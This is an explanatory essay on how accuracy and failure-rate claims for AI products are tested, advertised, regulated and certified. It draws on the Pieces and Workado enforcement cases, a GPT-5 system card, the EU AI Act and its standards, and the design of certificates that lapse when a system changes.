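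Such a low rate is also hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, someone would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At 15 minutes each, the checking would take 75,000 hours, so a hospital that saw the advertised rate could reasonably have asked who did it.

Texas announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. The attorney general's investigation had found that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained its rate was accurate. According to Legal Newsline, it also said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement, which carried no financial penalty. No court ruled on the figures, so the case doesn't establish the true rate.

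*Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), by the law firm WilmerHale, summarizes the state's settlement with Pieces. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must say what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, the kinds of data and models it used in training, and misuses that make wrong outputs more likely. The company may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods.

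The agreement lets Pieces avoid disclosing its definitions and methods if it hires an independent auditor whose findings support its advertising. This looks like a weak point, because an auditor can confirm that a rate is correct under the company's definition of "severe", but a hospital that never sees the definition still doesn't know which mistakes the rate leaves out. Pieces had a fair point that the industry has no agreed way to classify hallucinations by risk. Without one, two companies can use the same word for different mistakes, so each has to publish its own definition.

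### A rate from the wrong conditions

Workado sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the program as 98.3 percent accurate, mainly to marketers, advertisers and students. The US Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traced that figure to a test on academic text by students in Norway. The students, not Workado, had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

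The students had also tested the model on other kinds of writing and published the results. The model's best accuracy on a non-academic mix was 74.5 percent, and it caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. Workado never ran its own test on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

The FTC's complaint says that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" for customers checking AI-written marketing copy. The FTC's announcement of the case gave 53 percent as the accuracy on general-purpose content, although the complaint gives that figure only for AI-written text. If the 53.2 percent accuracy on AI texts and the 74.5 percent overall accuracy come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have classified 95.8 percent of the human texts correctly, because the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. It would then miss about 47 of 100 AI texts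 and wrongly flag about 4 of 100 human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag about 50 of each.

The detector wrongly flags about 4 in 100 students who wrote their own essays, and a teacher who uses it to find AI-written essays will miss nearly half of them. A single accuracy figure does not show the difference between these error rates, as with the eye test in the last section, and here the regulator's summary was misleading too.

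The FTC gave the settlement final approval in August 2025 by a vote of 3 to 0. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It may not make any claim about how well such a detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says the evidence must be sufficient "in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The proposed 20-year order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day after making a claim, and to email customers about the case.

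These terms cover much of the insurer's table. "Quantity" refers to the number of test cases, and "timeliness" rules out old results for a product that has changed. Filling in the conditions row honestly would have prevented the original advertisement, because the seller would have had to write "research abstracts" for a detector sold for marketing copy.

### A system card compared with the table

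Developers of large models publish most of their test results in system cards, reports that accompany a model and describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes a failure rate for ordinary use. OpenAI took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used another language model with web access to check the answers for factual errors. The "thinking" version of GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 4.8 percent of answers, compared with 22 percent for its predecessor, o3.

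This part of the card meets several of the insurer's requirements. It names the model, draws on the operational profile instead of a set of puzzles, and separates major errors from minor ones. But it doesn't give the number of prompts, so a reader can't work out an interval. It also doesn't report whether GPT-5 repeats the same error when a user asks again, or whether it sounds less certain when it is wrong.

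OpenAI followed good practice by checking its automatic judge against people, who agreed with it on 75 percent of the claims they reviewed. OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. That may be right, but the 4.8 percent figure is still somewhat uncertain. If the judge missed a fifth of the answers with a major error and flagged none of the others, the true rate would be 6 percent.

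A system card can't replace the insurer's own test, because it doesn't cover the insurer's task. OpenAI has also since replaced GPT-5 several times, so the figure applies to a model that few people still use.

### What the law requires

The orders against Pieces and Workado bind one company each, but the European Union's AI Act will apply to every developer of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The Act's *Article 15* requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

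Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, as amended in July 2026, those instructions must also cover the system's intended purpose, foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy, changes the developer has planned, its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, including software updates. "When appropriate", they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. A recital, an introductory passage that explains the law's aims, urges developers to avoid misleading statements (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*).

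Neither article mentions a confidence interval or the number of test cases. A developer that tested 100 cases and found one failure could declare 99 percent accuracy, although the true failure rate might be as high as 5.4 percent. The articles don't require repeated runs either. A system performs consistently over its lifecycle if its accuracy stays steady, even if, like the dice-rolling assistant, it gives the same claimant different answers on different days.

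These rules probably wouldn't apply to the insurer. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that settles claims for dented cars.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, also gave developers more time to comply with the high-risk rules. It postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because of delays in preparing technical standards. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

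This exemption suits conventional products better than learned ones. A developer might retrain a model without altering its architecture or purpose and see its failure rate rise from 1 to 3 percent. That change is certainly significant for users, but lawyers could argue over whether it is a significant change in design.

The standards are meant to specify how developers should measure accuracy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities presume a developer complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports that the European committee had published the quality management standard EN 18286 by July 2026. The methods for evaluating the accuracy of vision and language systems were still in development. The CEN-CENELEC draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) had gone out for comment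 only in May.

Sources disagree on the legal status of EN 18286. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* listed it in June as "Not Harmonized" under the Act, while Digital Policy Alert calls it a harmonised standard and gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took effect. Either way, it covers how a company manages quality, which a company can do well even if there is no agreed way to count its system's mistakes.

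The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure for AI standards to make up for delays. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that these standards can now skip the final vote if members support the draft, with any comments from members held for the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. Developers get a standard sooner, but it is published with some known faults.

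California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Illinois's SB 315 all deal with AI audits or the people who carry them out. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let the public report misconduct to that agency. SB 813 originally let private bodies certify AI models, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and damage.

Enrollment makes it harder for a bad auditor to disappear, but it doesn't specify what an audit must measure. Under the proposed legal defence, an injured person's case might have failed because of a certificate she had never seen, so the certificate would have needed to cover the failure that injured her.

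### Certifying products, processes, organizations and people

Buyers easily mistake one kind of certificate for another. A *product* certificate states that a particular product meets specified requirements. For the assistant, it might state that version 4.2 passed a test on 1,000 claims. A *process* certificate covers how developers built the product, as with aircraft software.

An *organization* can be certified for how it manages AI. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, an auditor can confirm that a company assigns responsibilities, keeps records and reviews its risks. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors. *People* can qualify as well, and Portail Qualité's list includes a European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. According to the same list, standards for certifying AI systems themselves are less advanced. A European framework for assessing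 these systems and international guidance on designing schemes to certify them were both still in development in July.

Buyers can misunderstand what a certificate covers, as happened with breast implants made by the French company PIP. The German body TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system under European law and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. During this time, PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hiding this from the inspectors. Patients and surgeons saw a mark of approval on the implants, but TÜV had not tested the filling.

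An insurer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could give its customers the same false impression. Even if its managers keep excellent records, its assistant might make errors on a fifth of the claims written in a second language.

Certifying the assistant as if it were a human adjuster would be unreliable, even though it does the same job. An exam written for people can't establish that a model is competent, as explained earlier, and a model, unlike an adjuster, may lose a skill at its next update. Certifiers could, however, copy the power of licensing authorities to withdraw a licence for bad work at any time.

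### When a certificate should lapse

Suppose the insurer updates its assistant every month. A certificate for version 4.2 doesn't cover version 4.3, and a full test of 1,000 claims takes an adjuster 250 hours at 15 minutes per claim. A process certificate would still be valid after an update, but it wouldn't show that the new version works.

An insurer that uses AI to settle claims can have a certifier test one version thoroughly and approve a procedure for checking later ones. For each update, staff run the old and new versions on 1,000 fresh claims and examine only those on which the two disagree. If both versions are right about a claim, they give the same settlement, so at least one is wrong whenever they disagree.

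Say the versions disagree on 12 claims. The new version is right on 6, the old one is right on 5, and both are wrong on the last. The update has reduced failures by one in 1,000 claims, and staff learned this in 3 hours instead of 250. They also found 5 claims that the assistant used to settle correctly and now gets wrong. If all 5 involve hail damage, the insurer should hold back the update even though the average has improved.

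This comparison can't detect claims that both versions get wrong in the same way. It also works less well for an assistant whose answers vary from run to run, because some disagreements will be due to chance. The insurer still needs its daily random check of 100 settlements, which should find about 30 failures a month. Suppose the certificate lapses automatically in any month with 45 or more failures. An unchanged assistant would lose its certificate in fewer than one month in 100, while one whose failure rate had reached the managers' limit of 2 percent would lose it in about 98 months in 100.

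A fixed expiry date is useful but not enough, because a system can change many times before that date. Under the AI Act, certificates from outside assessors can last up to five years for AI in products and four years for uses listed in the Act. The insurer, which retrains its system monthly, would release 48 versions in four years. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but it exempts changes that the developer specified in advance and had assessed at the start. This exemption is reasonable if the developer also specified a limit on how much performance may change. A plan that says only "monthly retraining" would let the certificate stay valid for versions that perform very differently from the one assessed.

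The certificate should also lapse when the assistant's use changes. If the insurer starts selling in another country, its September sample no longer represents its claims, even if nobody has altered the assistant.

### Whether certificates inform or reassure

Most buyers can't test a system themselves. A hospital could hardly have checked 300,000 of Pieces' summaries, but one auditor could check them once for all the company's customers. An auditor also knows what to look for. Workado's customers could have found the students' published results if they had known the students existed. A certifier can also withdraw its approval later, which gives a developer a reason to keep testing after the sale.

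Critics reply that certifiers usually depend on fees from the companies they assess, and that careless companies have the most to gain from a seal of approval. The economist Benjamin Edelman found some evidence for this among websites in the 2000s. Sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one.

Suppose 80 percent of claims assistants on the market meet a buyer's standard, and a strict certifier passes 95 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. If every developer applies, about 97 percent of certified assistants will be good, so the certificate is well worth having. If a lenient certifier passes the same share of good assistants but 60 percent of the bad ones, only about 86 percent of certified assistants will be good. If all the bad developers apply to the lenient certifier but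 only half of the good ones do, the figure falls to 76 percent, which is worse than the 80 percent chance of getting a good assistant by picking one from the market at random.

A certificate can also make people less careful. The adjusters who stopped reading settlements after hearing "99 percent reliable" would probably have stopped sooner if an official body had confirmed the number.

Both sides can be right, because their examples involve different kinds of certificate. The critics' case is strongest against a seal with no supporting statement. If the certificate comes with a statement that defines failure and identifies the sample and the system version tested, a buyer can see whether it applies to her own use. She can also ask the certifier how many applicants it has rejected, and be wary if it has rejected none.
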